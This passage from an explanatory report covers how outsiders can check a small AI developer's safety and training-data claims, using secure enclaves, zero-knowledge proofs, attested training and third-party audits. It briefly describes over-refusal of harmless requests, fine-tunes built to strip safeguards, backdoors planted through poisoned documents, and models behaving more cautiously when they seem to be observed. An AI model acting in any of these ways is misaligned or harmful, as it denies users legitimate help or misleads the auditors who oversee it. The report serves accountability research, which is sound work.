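| All four small models | 2,688 | 362 (13%) | 147 (5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 815 (24%) | 324 (10%) |

The keyword filter and the AI judge will have missed some cards. But the count of 147 is also generous, because a card that openly describes removing safeguards appears to count as documenting something about safety. Bengio and colleagues note that some people make derivatives specifically for this purpose.

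Han and Takahashi then chose 12 models to compare with the official assistant versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They used 15 public benchmarks that cover harmful requests, help with hacking, refusals of harmless requests, and general ability. The results varied widely:

| Derivative | Purpose | Safety note on card | Safety on harmful requests | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
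| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | Conversation | Yes | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | Programming | No | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Step-by-step reasoning | No | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Programming | No | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | Using software tools | Yes | +18.5 | −29.7 |

(Changes in percentage points from the official assistant. Negative numbers are worse.)

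Aegis-SFT-DPO is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on model cards. Its maker trained it on a content safety dataset and mentioned this on the card, yet it was 14 points less safe than the model it started from. Vikhr-Instruct became safer than its starting model, though its card has no safety note.

The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but one of them is Meta's own model from before it was trained as an assistant, so it isn't a derivative of the assistant. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, nearly two-thirds of which comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. The four Qwen derivatives were no less safe on average, but their acceptance of harmless requests fell by 20 points. A counselling assistant that changed this way might turn away people who only wanted to talk about a bad week.

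Han and Takahashi picked these models by hand, mostly from those with informative cards, so the averages are weak evidence about derivatives in general. They also gave every model the same instructions, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. A customer who runs a derivative without such instructions might see larger losses in safety. Still, the results show that a derivative can become much safer or much less safe than its base, and that its stated purpose is a poor predictor of which will happen.

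The white-box measurement that Han and Takahashi tried does not appear able to replace this testing. In each model, they located the internal direction most associated with refusing and measured how far fine-tuning had turned it. The size of the turn was only weakly related to how much the model had deteriorated. In Sushi-Coder, the direction had barely moved, although the model's safety score had fallen by 13.5 points.

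They also offer a remedy, a small add-on that strengthens refusals without further training. It raised the Llama models' safety by about 8.5 points on average, more than those models had lost. On the Qwen models, gains in safety tended to come with more refusals of harmless requests or lower general ability. Using the add-on produces another model, which its maker would also have to test.

An outsider can ask the counselling company for results from the same tests on both the base model and its own assistant. If the company has only the base developer's figures, its claim about the assistant is unsupported.

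### Adding the training data and code

A few developers publish everything. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released OLMo with its training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their findings against it. Their weight comparison had pointed to Midjourney, an image-generation service. About 0.1% of the 3,000 examples they sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data were about Midjourney.

The check also found no direction in the weights that was about politics, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples were. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. An auditor who finds no trace of some kind of data in the weights therefore can't conclude that the developer didn't use it. Checking a claim such as "trained only on consented data" requires access to the data itself.

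Outsiders who have the data can search it for scraped web pages, missing licences or copies of the test questions. They can't tell from the files alone whether the developer left something out, but they can retrain the model with the published code and see whether they get the same result. This is cheap for a derivative like the counselling assistant, but far too expensive for most outsiders to do with a large base model. Small differences are normal, because graphics cards don't always add numbers in the same order. But if the retrained assistant behaved very differently from the one on sale, the published data or code would be incomplete or wrong.

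But the company can't simply publish its 50,000 transcripts. They contain what clients told their counsellors, and clients who agreed to let the company train on those words probably didn't agree to let strangers read them.

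## Can a developer prove a claim without handing over the model?

The counselling company wants to keep its fine-tuned weights from competitors and its transcripts from strangers. An auditor wants to keep the test questions from the company, because the company could train the assistant on them. Users need to know that the assistant on their phones is the one the auditor tested. Normally, either the company hands over its weights under a contract, or the auditor sends the questions to the company's servers and hopes nobody keeps a copy.

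### Running the test inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change what runs inside. The processor also uses a secret key to sign an attestation, a statement that a particular program ran on a particular model.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety audit around such an enclave:

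1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new encryption key. The processor signs a statement that identifies both.
3. The company and the auditor check the signature. The company then encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave computes a hash of the weights and another of the test. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
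5. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
6. The processor signs a statement that ties the score to both hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
7. To serve the assistant, the company loads the weights into a new enclave, which shuts down if their hash differs from the one in the log. Every reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the user's message, the model and the audit score.

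The last step gives much firmer evidence than a statistical comparison of replies, but the hash has to cover more than the weights. A one-line change to the company's instructions could alter the assistant's behaviour without changing the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar system for funding agencies that also records the prompt template and the scoring rubric. The counselling company would need to include its instructions and filters in the hash. Someone outside the company should also check the signatures, because the company wrote the app that would check them on users' phones.

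Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The enclaves had limited memory and couldn't use graphics cards, so the team compressed the model.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
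| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics card, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Based on the prices in the paper's table, a processor with an enclave costs 48 times as much as a graphics card. The paper's stated figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. If the counselling company's 4,000 test conversations averaged 1,500 tokens each, running them in one such enclave would take about 38 days and cost about $350.

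Most of that delay comes from doing without a graphics card, and newer cards have their own secure mode. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that this mode slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured the extra time that hashing and signing take on an Nvidia H100 card. A general-knowledge test of Llama 3.1 8B took eight or nine minutes, and hashing and signing took up 2% to 11% of that time, depending on how the enclave loaded the questions. A simulated chat session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227. Nvidia's later Blackwell cards also encrypt the links between cards, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, so a secure system can spread a large model over several of them.

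### Whom one must still trust

An attestation is trustworthy only if the hardware that produces it is secure. In the prototype, Amazon supplied the secure hardware and ran the cloud service, so everyone had to trust Amazon. Enclaves also have flaws, and Schnabl and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used misleading memory modules or malicious interrupts. They suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this would increase the risk to the company and the auditor, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

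Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing that reveal secrets) from their security analysis. This is a serious gap if a startup runs the audit on its own machine, because the startup has the most to gain from cheating and could tamper with the hardware. Renting the machine from a cloud provider makes such tampering much harder.

Outsiders must also trust the auditor and the regulator, because they see only a hash of the test and can't tell whether the questions were good. The design lets a company audit a compressed copy of its model and serve the full version, with an attestation that the copy came from the original, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge, partly because it also had a shorter context.

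Tests of counselling are also a problem, because clinicians need to read the conversations and the enclave releases only a score. The auditor could load an AI grader along with the questions. The enclave would then encrypt the conversations the grader flags, and a random sample of the rest, so that only the clinicians can read them. The published protocol doesn't include this step, but adding it wouldn't require new technology.

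### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a stated result, which reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. With such a proof, the auditor needn't trust a hardware maker. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the idea to a trained language model:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring formula and the range of acceptable scores. The developer fixes the model's architecture.
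2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a sealed envelope, it hides the contents but prevents the developer from changing them later.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and sends back the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment and accepts the result if the score is in range.

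If the auditor sent the texts before the commitment, the developer could train a copy of the assistant on them, commit to that copy and truthfully prove an excellent score. Once the developer has committed, a proof based on any other weights will fail. However, the developer eventually sees the texts, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version. If the test runs inside an enclave, the texts can stay secret and the auditor can reuse them.

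A language model spends most of its time multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, and the auditor has to check the totals without redoing the work. Suppose the developer claims that 2ⁿ numbers add up to *c*. A polynomial *g* gives one of these numbers for each string of *n* zeros and ones:

Σ *g*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) = *c*

The developer replaces the first digit with a variable *X*, sums *g* over all values of the other digits, and sends the result, a short polynomial *g*₁(*X*). The auditor checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *c*, picks a random number *r*, and asks the developer to prove in the same way that the remaining sum, with *r* in place of the first digit, equals *g*₁(*r*). After *n* rounds, one value of *g* is left, which the auditor checks using the commitment.

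A developer who starts with a false total must send a false polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* values of *X*, and the auditor picks from about 2²⁵⁵ values, so the chance that the false total goes undetected is at most *dn*/2²⁵⁵. With *n* = 23 and *d* = 4, the largest values Liang and colleagues needed, that chance is less than 1 in 2²⁴⁸. Random masking keeps the messages from revealing anything about the weights.

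Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The commitment takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer makes it only once per version. At the reported rate, the commitment for an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 18 minutes.

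Liang and colleagues estimated these times by running the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and adding up the results, not by running complete proofs about real models. They had an A100 graphics card to themselves for these measurements, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when others were using it. Still, the figures are a large advance on earlier work. In April 2026, Bicakci considered such proofs too computationally demanding for routine use with models of tens of billions of parameters.

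The proof also covers a narrower test than the counselling company needs. For safety, the auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to a supplied text, such as a refusal. The company needs a test in which the assistant writes its own replies through ten rounds of pressure and someone grades them. Even if a proof could cover a whole conversation in 512 tokens, the company's 4,000 conversations would take more than four days on one card, at roughly 100 seconds each.

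A proved score doesn't show which model customers get, either. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses this by proving that an individual reply came from the committed model. Each proof takes minutes, so the method suits occasional checks but not live chat. An auditor should ask for proofs of replies that users have already received. Otherwise the company could use the committed model only when it knows a check is coming.

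### Proving how a model was trained

Publishing the training data and code doesn't prove that they produced the published weights. Even an outsider who could afford to retrain the model would usually get only a near match. A near match doesn't rule out tampering, because a handful of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026).

Zero-knowledge proofs of the training itself are far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs 882 seconds for each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, the counselling company's roughly 1,560 fine-tuning steps would take 16 days, and its model is about 800 times larger than that network.

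Attested training is much more practical. The developer trains the model in an enclave, and the processor signs a report containing hashes of the code, the data and the resulting weights. If someone changes any of them, the report no longer matches. Zingg and colleagues point out that this shifts trust from the developer to the hardware maker. They also note that so far it has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, the only training the counselling company does.

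Chantasantitam and colleagues tried almost what the company would need. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 examples in roughly four and a half hours, and hashing and signing added 0.2% to 1.4% to the training time. Counselling transcripts are longer than those examples, so training would take longer, but hashing should remain a small part of the total time.

Training software usually reads examples from a disk in random order, which gives the operator a chance to swap some of them. To detect swaps, the enclave hashes each example with its position number as the example is read, then multiplies the hashes together. The product is the same whatever order the examples are read in, but it changes if anyone replaces one.

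Not every developer can get a secure graphics card. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most available enclaves run on ordinary processors, where full training is often impractical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes training on ordinary graphics cards, keeping cryptographic records, and then recomputing a sample of the work in an enclave. Such spot checks are good at catching widespread cheating but often miss isolated cheating. An auditor who checks a random 5% of the steps has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 dishonest steps, but only a 5% chance of catching a single dishonest step, which may be enough to add a few poisoned examples.

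Another approach is to make training exactly repeatable. The order in which graphics cards add numbers can change the result because they round after each addition. If a card keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. These differences build up during training.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every addition, the random numbers and the order of the data. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters and published the data, the code and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result down to the last bit. No single volunteer could replay the whole run, so many people have to share the work. The method removes the need to trust a hardware maker, but the core operations run several times slower, and the model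 did worse than its peers on benchmarks.

Public replay wouldn't suit the counselling company because its transcripts are private. Zingg and colleagues argue that even attested training gives the public full guarantees only when the data, code and weights are open, since outsiders otherwise have nothing to compare with the hashes. For private data, Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to vouch for the correct hash. An auditor who had read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement could do this.

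### The company's two claims

For the claim "never encourages self-harm", secure hardware could at most show that the assistant with this hash, including its instructions and filters, failed 64 of the 4,000 conversations in the test with that hash. This would stop the company from inventing the numbers or testing one model and selling another. But an attestation can't show that the test was hard, that its questions resemble what distressed users write, or that the grader recognises encouragement when it sounds kind. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is not a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

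If a company claims its assistant was "trained only on consented data", attested fine-tuning can show that the company's own training used only the data it disclosed. If the signed record starts with the public base model and ends with the assistant on sale, it rules out a second, undisclosed set of transcripts. It doesn't show what data the base model's developer used.

The enclave also cannot show that anyone consented. It receives 50,000 files and perhaps a column that says "yes" beside each one. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about oracles, programs that fetch outside data and prove where it came from. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Similarly, the company could prove that every transcript matches an entry in a clinic's consent register, but not that the clients signed or that the form mentioned AI training,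 because those facts depend on events outside the computer.

An auditor therefore has to read the forms and, with the clinic's help, ask some of the clients. If each transcript came from a different client and 300 randomly chosen clients all confirmed their consent, the rule of three would put the share without consent below 1%, with 95% confidence. Up to 500 transcripts could still lack consent, so the evidence wouldn't justify the word "only". The auditor should also ask what happens when a client withdraws consent, because deleting the transcript doesn't remove its influence from the trained weights.

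### What small developers can use now

At almost no cost, the company can publish a hash of its weights, instructions and filters before each test. The auditor then chooses the questions and watches the test on the company's servers under a confidentiality agreement. zkLLMPoT relies on the same order, with the company committing to a model before the questions are chosen, but it also requires difficult mathematics. The company could still serve customers a different model, so the auditor would need to come back and hash the running system. Zingg and colleagues suggest unannounced, periodic checks for closed models.

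Attested fine-tuning and testing are feasible for a startup with good engineers. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure support graphics cards with a secure mode, according to Chantasantitam and colleagues. Bicakci notes that Microsoft also has a service that runs language models in enclaves and lets outsiders verify which model, software and system prompt it has approved. Engineering is likely to be the main obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues complain of limited documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software, and the code for *PAL\*M* was planned for release only after peer review.

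Zero-knowledge audits are still research prototypes, and a startup has little reason to wait for them. Exact replay is an option mainly for groups that train a small model from scratch on data they can publish. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could make its own steps repeatable, but not the original training.

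## Who could audit small developers, and what would it cost?

Most of these methods still need a competent outsider. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines a developer's claims using non-public information. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, few organisations could do this rigorously for leading models in 2025. There is also no agreed standard for these audits.

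### The available checkers

| Kind of checker | Examples | Who pays | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation nonprofits | METR, Transluce, SecureBio | Mostly donors | Tests of leading models |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Tests of leading models, sometimes before release |
| Academic groups | University laboratories | Universities and research grants | Benchmarks and studies of public models |
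| Accounting, consulting and security firms | Schellman, Accenture, PacketLabs | The company under examination | Checks of controls and security |
| Insurers | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Businesses that buy cover | Standards and tests that help set the terms of cover |

These organisations are small compared with the industry. METR names 25 technical staff on its website. It relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its main publication between March and June 2026 was a risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that period METR also evaluated an OpenAI model before release and reviewed large companies' own risk assessments. None of the work METR lists concerned a small developer.

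Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Scientific American that he had audited around 30 AI companies (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Universities could probably supply many more auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests training graduate students and researchers to do paid audit work. This might suit small developers especially well, since a good graduate student can already run an 8-billion-parameter model and analyse the results.

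Insurers have a motive that the others lack, because they lose money if they believe a false safety claim and have to pay for the harm. But Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. A counselling app would be hard to insure, since one lawsuit over a death could cost more than many years of premiums.

### How the largest laboratories attract the experts

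In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six are technical staff, work with one company occupies about a quarter of the technical staff METR lists.

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

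The older terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

Under the new terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that they rested on redacted evidence. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, even though METR probably had the deepest access any outside evaluator has had to an AI company.

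Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is expanding its work with outside evaluators too.

METR studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, so it was never likely to audit a counselling app. Small developers also have to compete with frontier laboratories for anyone who can design a sound test of a language model, and they can't offer the same pay or sense of importance.

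But auditing a small developer also takes fewer rare skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team should mirror the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Auditing Anthropic this way would take a large group of specialists, while auditing the counselling company might take an engineer, a clinician and someone who understands data protection.

Small developers' claims are also easier to check. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that methods for measuring the risk of losing control remain unsettled. A claim like "never encourages self-harm" is ambiguous in places, but an auditor and a clinician could resolve most of the ambiguities in an afternoon.

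### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from three weeks of API access to years of work inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit supports and how much it relies on the company's own statements.

| Level | What the auditor can access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | Rough cost |
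|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | Failures that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, at least several months | Also logs, samples of training data, incident records and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff ignore | $1 million or more |
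| AAL-3, several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Very little | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

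Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

An audit's conclusions should match its level. After an AAL-1 audit of the counselling assistant, an auditor could write that they had tested it through the API for three weeks and found no conversation in which it encouraged self-harm. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's published failure rates were reproducible and that it had followed its own release procedure. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had hidden a second set of transcripts.

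### AAL-1 for a ten-person startup

The proposal doesn't cover the counselling company. Brundage and colleagues address developers whose closed models are no more than a year behind the best, and leave out businesses that build on other models without greatly extending their capabilities. But much of AAL-1 would be easy to apply. The company would have to provide:

- API access to the current assistant, the previous version and the base model, with a way to turn the app's filters off
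- the assistant's instructions and a short description of its filters
- the results of its own tests and a list of known incidents
- a signed statement about how it trained the model and on what data
- interviews with the people who train the assistant and decide when to release it

If two employees each spent half their time on this for three weeks, the audit would take up a tenth of the company's working time, a real but bearable burden for a startup. The auditor should also test through ordinary customer accounts. Krywko reports a Transluce study in which leading models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI laboratory's employee.

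An AAL-1 audit can reveal more about a startup than about a large laboratory, because at a large company it covers only one system among many. Brundage and colleagues make an exception to this limitation for a company that does almost nothing except develop the audited system, which describes the counselling company well.

Some of the access that defines higher levels would also cost little at this scale. The company could give the auditor a copy of its weights under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could interview all ten employees in two days. AAL-1 wouldn't be enough to verify the claim that the company trained the assistant "only on consented data", because the auditor would mostly be relying on the company's signed statement. Checking the transcripts and consent forms requires access that starts at AAL-2. The audit could therefore use different levels for the two claims,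 as long as the auditor made this clear in the report.

The base model remains a weak point. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model. The counselling company can't arrange that examination, but its auditor can at least run the same behavioural tests on the base model.

### Certificates a small company can buy

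A startup is more likely to buy a certificate than an audit of this kind, because business customers often ask for certificates and an established industry sells them.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An assessor checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibility for it, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls that protect customers' data. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. AIUC-1, a newer standard from the insurance startup AIUC, covers AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1 and includes quarterly technical tests.

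| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Does the assessor test the model? | Evidence for "never encourages self-harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records | No, but they may ask whether the company does | Weak |
| SOC 2 | Security and other controls over customers' data | No | Almost none |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and the behaviour of AI agents | Yes | Some, if the tests include conversations about self-harm |

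A company could hold the first two and still sell an assistant that helps write farewell notes. Neither standard covers particular replies, so this isn't a flaw in them, but customers may see a badge next to the word "safe" and assume someone tested the assistant. SOC 2 is more useful to a clinic that wants to know whether its clients' conversations are secure.

Prices are hard to estimate because assessors usually quote for each client, and many public price guides come from firms that sell audits or software to prepare for them. As a rough guide, a first ISO 42001 assessment of a ten-person company might take an assessor a week, which is $6,000 at $150 an hour. The company's own preparation could easily cost more. A type 2 SOC 2 report probably takes longer, because the accountant has to sample months of records. AIUC-1 adds repeated testing, so it should cost more than a review of documents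 alone.

### What a test of 300,000 conversations would cost

By the rule of three, supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. At 2,000 tokens each, they would use 600 million tokens and cost $600 at $1 per million. On the graphics card that Schnabl and colleagues used to run a model of this size, they would cost $720, at $1.20 per million tokens. The $720 estimate is probably too high, because the card seems to have handled one conversation at a time, and a server that handles many at once costs much less per token.

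Another model has to play the user, and a stronger one has to grade the conversations. Suppose the grader reads 3,000 tokens per conversation, including its instructions, and writes a 200-token verdict. Suppose it costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and that clinicians and engineers both charge $150 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the assistant | 600 million tokens at $1.20 per million | $720 |
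| Simulating the users | A model of similar size | $720 |
| AI grading | 900 million tokens read, 60 million written | $3,600 |
| Preparing the test | 100 hours of clinicians' time | $15,000 |
| Reading conversations | 87 hours of clinicians' time | $13,000 |
| Running the test, analysis and report | 120 hours of an engineer's time | $18,000 |
| Total | | About $51,000 |

People account for 90% of the total. The models would have to cost nine times as much before computing caught up.

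The reading time is for two clinicians, each reading about 300 false alarms and 1,000 of the conversations that passed, at two minutes per conversation. Paying one clinician to read all 300,000 conversations would cost $1.5 million.

The 1,000 passing conversations can't show that the grader catches nearly every failure. Even if the clinicians find nothing wrong with them, the rule of three still allows for missed failures in up to 0.3% of conversations, or about 900 in the full test. Part of the preparation time therefore goes into writing 300 conversations in which the assistant clearly encourages self-harm. If the grader catches all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such failures, which is good enough if the invented failures resemble real ones. The random sample is still worth reading because it may contain a kind of failure that nobody thought to invent.

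Testing a weaker claim wouldn't save much money. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" needs only 3,000 clean conversations, which cuts the computing cost to about $50, but the preparation and most of the reading remain, so the total falls only to about $43,000. The auditor should still start with a small test. In the company's own invented test, the assistant failed 2.9% of the conversations with a pretext, so an auditor who ran 300 similar ones would expect about nine failures. The company should then fix the problem before anyone pays for the other 299,700.

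To make this test more like the mixed audit described above, the auditor might spend another 80 hours on documents and interviews, which would add $12,000. Asking 300 randomly chosen clients whether they consented, at 15 minutes each, would add about $11,000. The whole audit would cost about $74,000, a quarter of the lowest estimate for AAL-1 at a leading developer. For comparison, METR (2025) said that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, enough for nearly 70 such audits.

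Repeating the test for a new version might cost about $24,000, because the auditor could reuse the instructions and the invented failures. A ten-person startup would still find it hard to afford four repeat tests a year.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the simplest arrangement, the company chooses and pays its auditor, as in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They want fees that don't depend on the findings, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for research on ways to pay auditors that don't rely on the audited company.

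In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Small developers are unlikely to provide that large a share. A $74,000 client would account for less than 4% of an audit firm's $2 million revenue, and the firm could afford to lose it.

Shopping for a lenient auditor is a greater risk, because a small company can approach several firms without anyone noticing. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of passing any one auditor's test. A company that tries three independent auditors has a 66% chance of at least one pass, and it can publish that report and withhold the others. Standard contracts could reduce this risk by requiring companies to disclose every audit they start, including those they abandon. The company can also look for an auditor who will accept a narrow scope. An auditor who agrees to test only direct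 requests for help with self-harm may write an honest report that leaves out most of the failures.

An auditor that refuses fees may still lack independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. Gyges cites social ties that METR has disclosed, free model access that may be worth millions of dollars, and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Scientific American that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

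These concerns are serious, but in May METR (2026) published a review concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research. One critical review doesn't prove that METR is independent, but a captured auditor would have been less likely to publish it.

Many advocates of more auditing would benefit from it. Desai complains that the White House accord requires outside assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence means. The criticism is fair, but Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff from METR, Transluce, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence if governments adopted the paper's recommendations. Large developers have the opposite interest, and the Frontier Model Forum's report lets them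 decide when an outside assessment is appropriate. Desai's warning that expensive assurance would shut out smaller firms is more persuasive because Schellman sells assurance.

### Illinois and licensed verifiers

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the annual audits that Illinois will require of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then makes any permitted redactions, sends the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary.

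The law requires auditors to be independent and to have suitable experience and access to the materials they need. But the developer hires the auditor and decides what to redact from the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see that report. The audit mainly concerns compliance and management, so a developer could pass without the auditor testing a model.

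It is also unclear who will do these audits. The opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Accounting firms understand controls and evidence, and evaluation nonprofits understand models, but few organisations are strong in both.

One proposal is to license auditors. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large frontier developers would then hire. Virginia's SB 384 only directs state officials to study whether such a system would be feasible and what effects it would have. Brundage and colleagues favour a related idea, a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public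 companies.

None of these measures would require the counselling company to hire a verifier. A public list of licensed verifiers could still help it, because a startup has no good way to judge a verifier's competence, and its customers are even less able to. In the first few years, though, licensed verifiers would probably be busy with developers legally required to hire them, so they could charge small clients high prices.

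## What happened when past claims were examined?

Few small developers have paid for an audit like the ones just described, so most of the evidence about whether their claims are accurate comes from disputes. In the six cases below, outsiders or regulators examined what an AI company had said about its product. The cases can't show what share of developers' claims are false, because people rarely look closely at a claim unless they already doubt it. Most of the cases concern accuracy or bias, and none involves a developer that called its model "aligned".

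### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who runs the writing-software startup HyperWrite, announced that he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B into "the world's top open-source model". He published benchmark scores to support this and put the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone with the hardware could test them.

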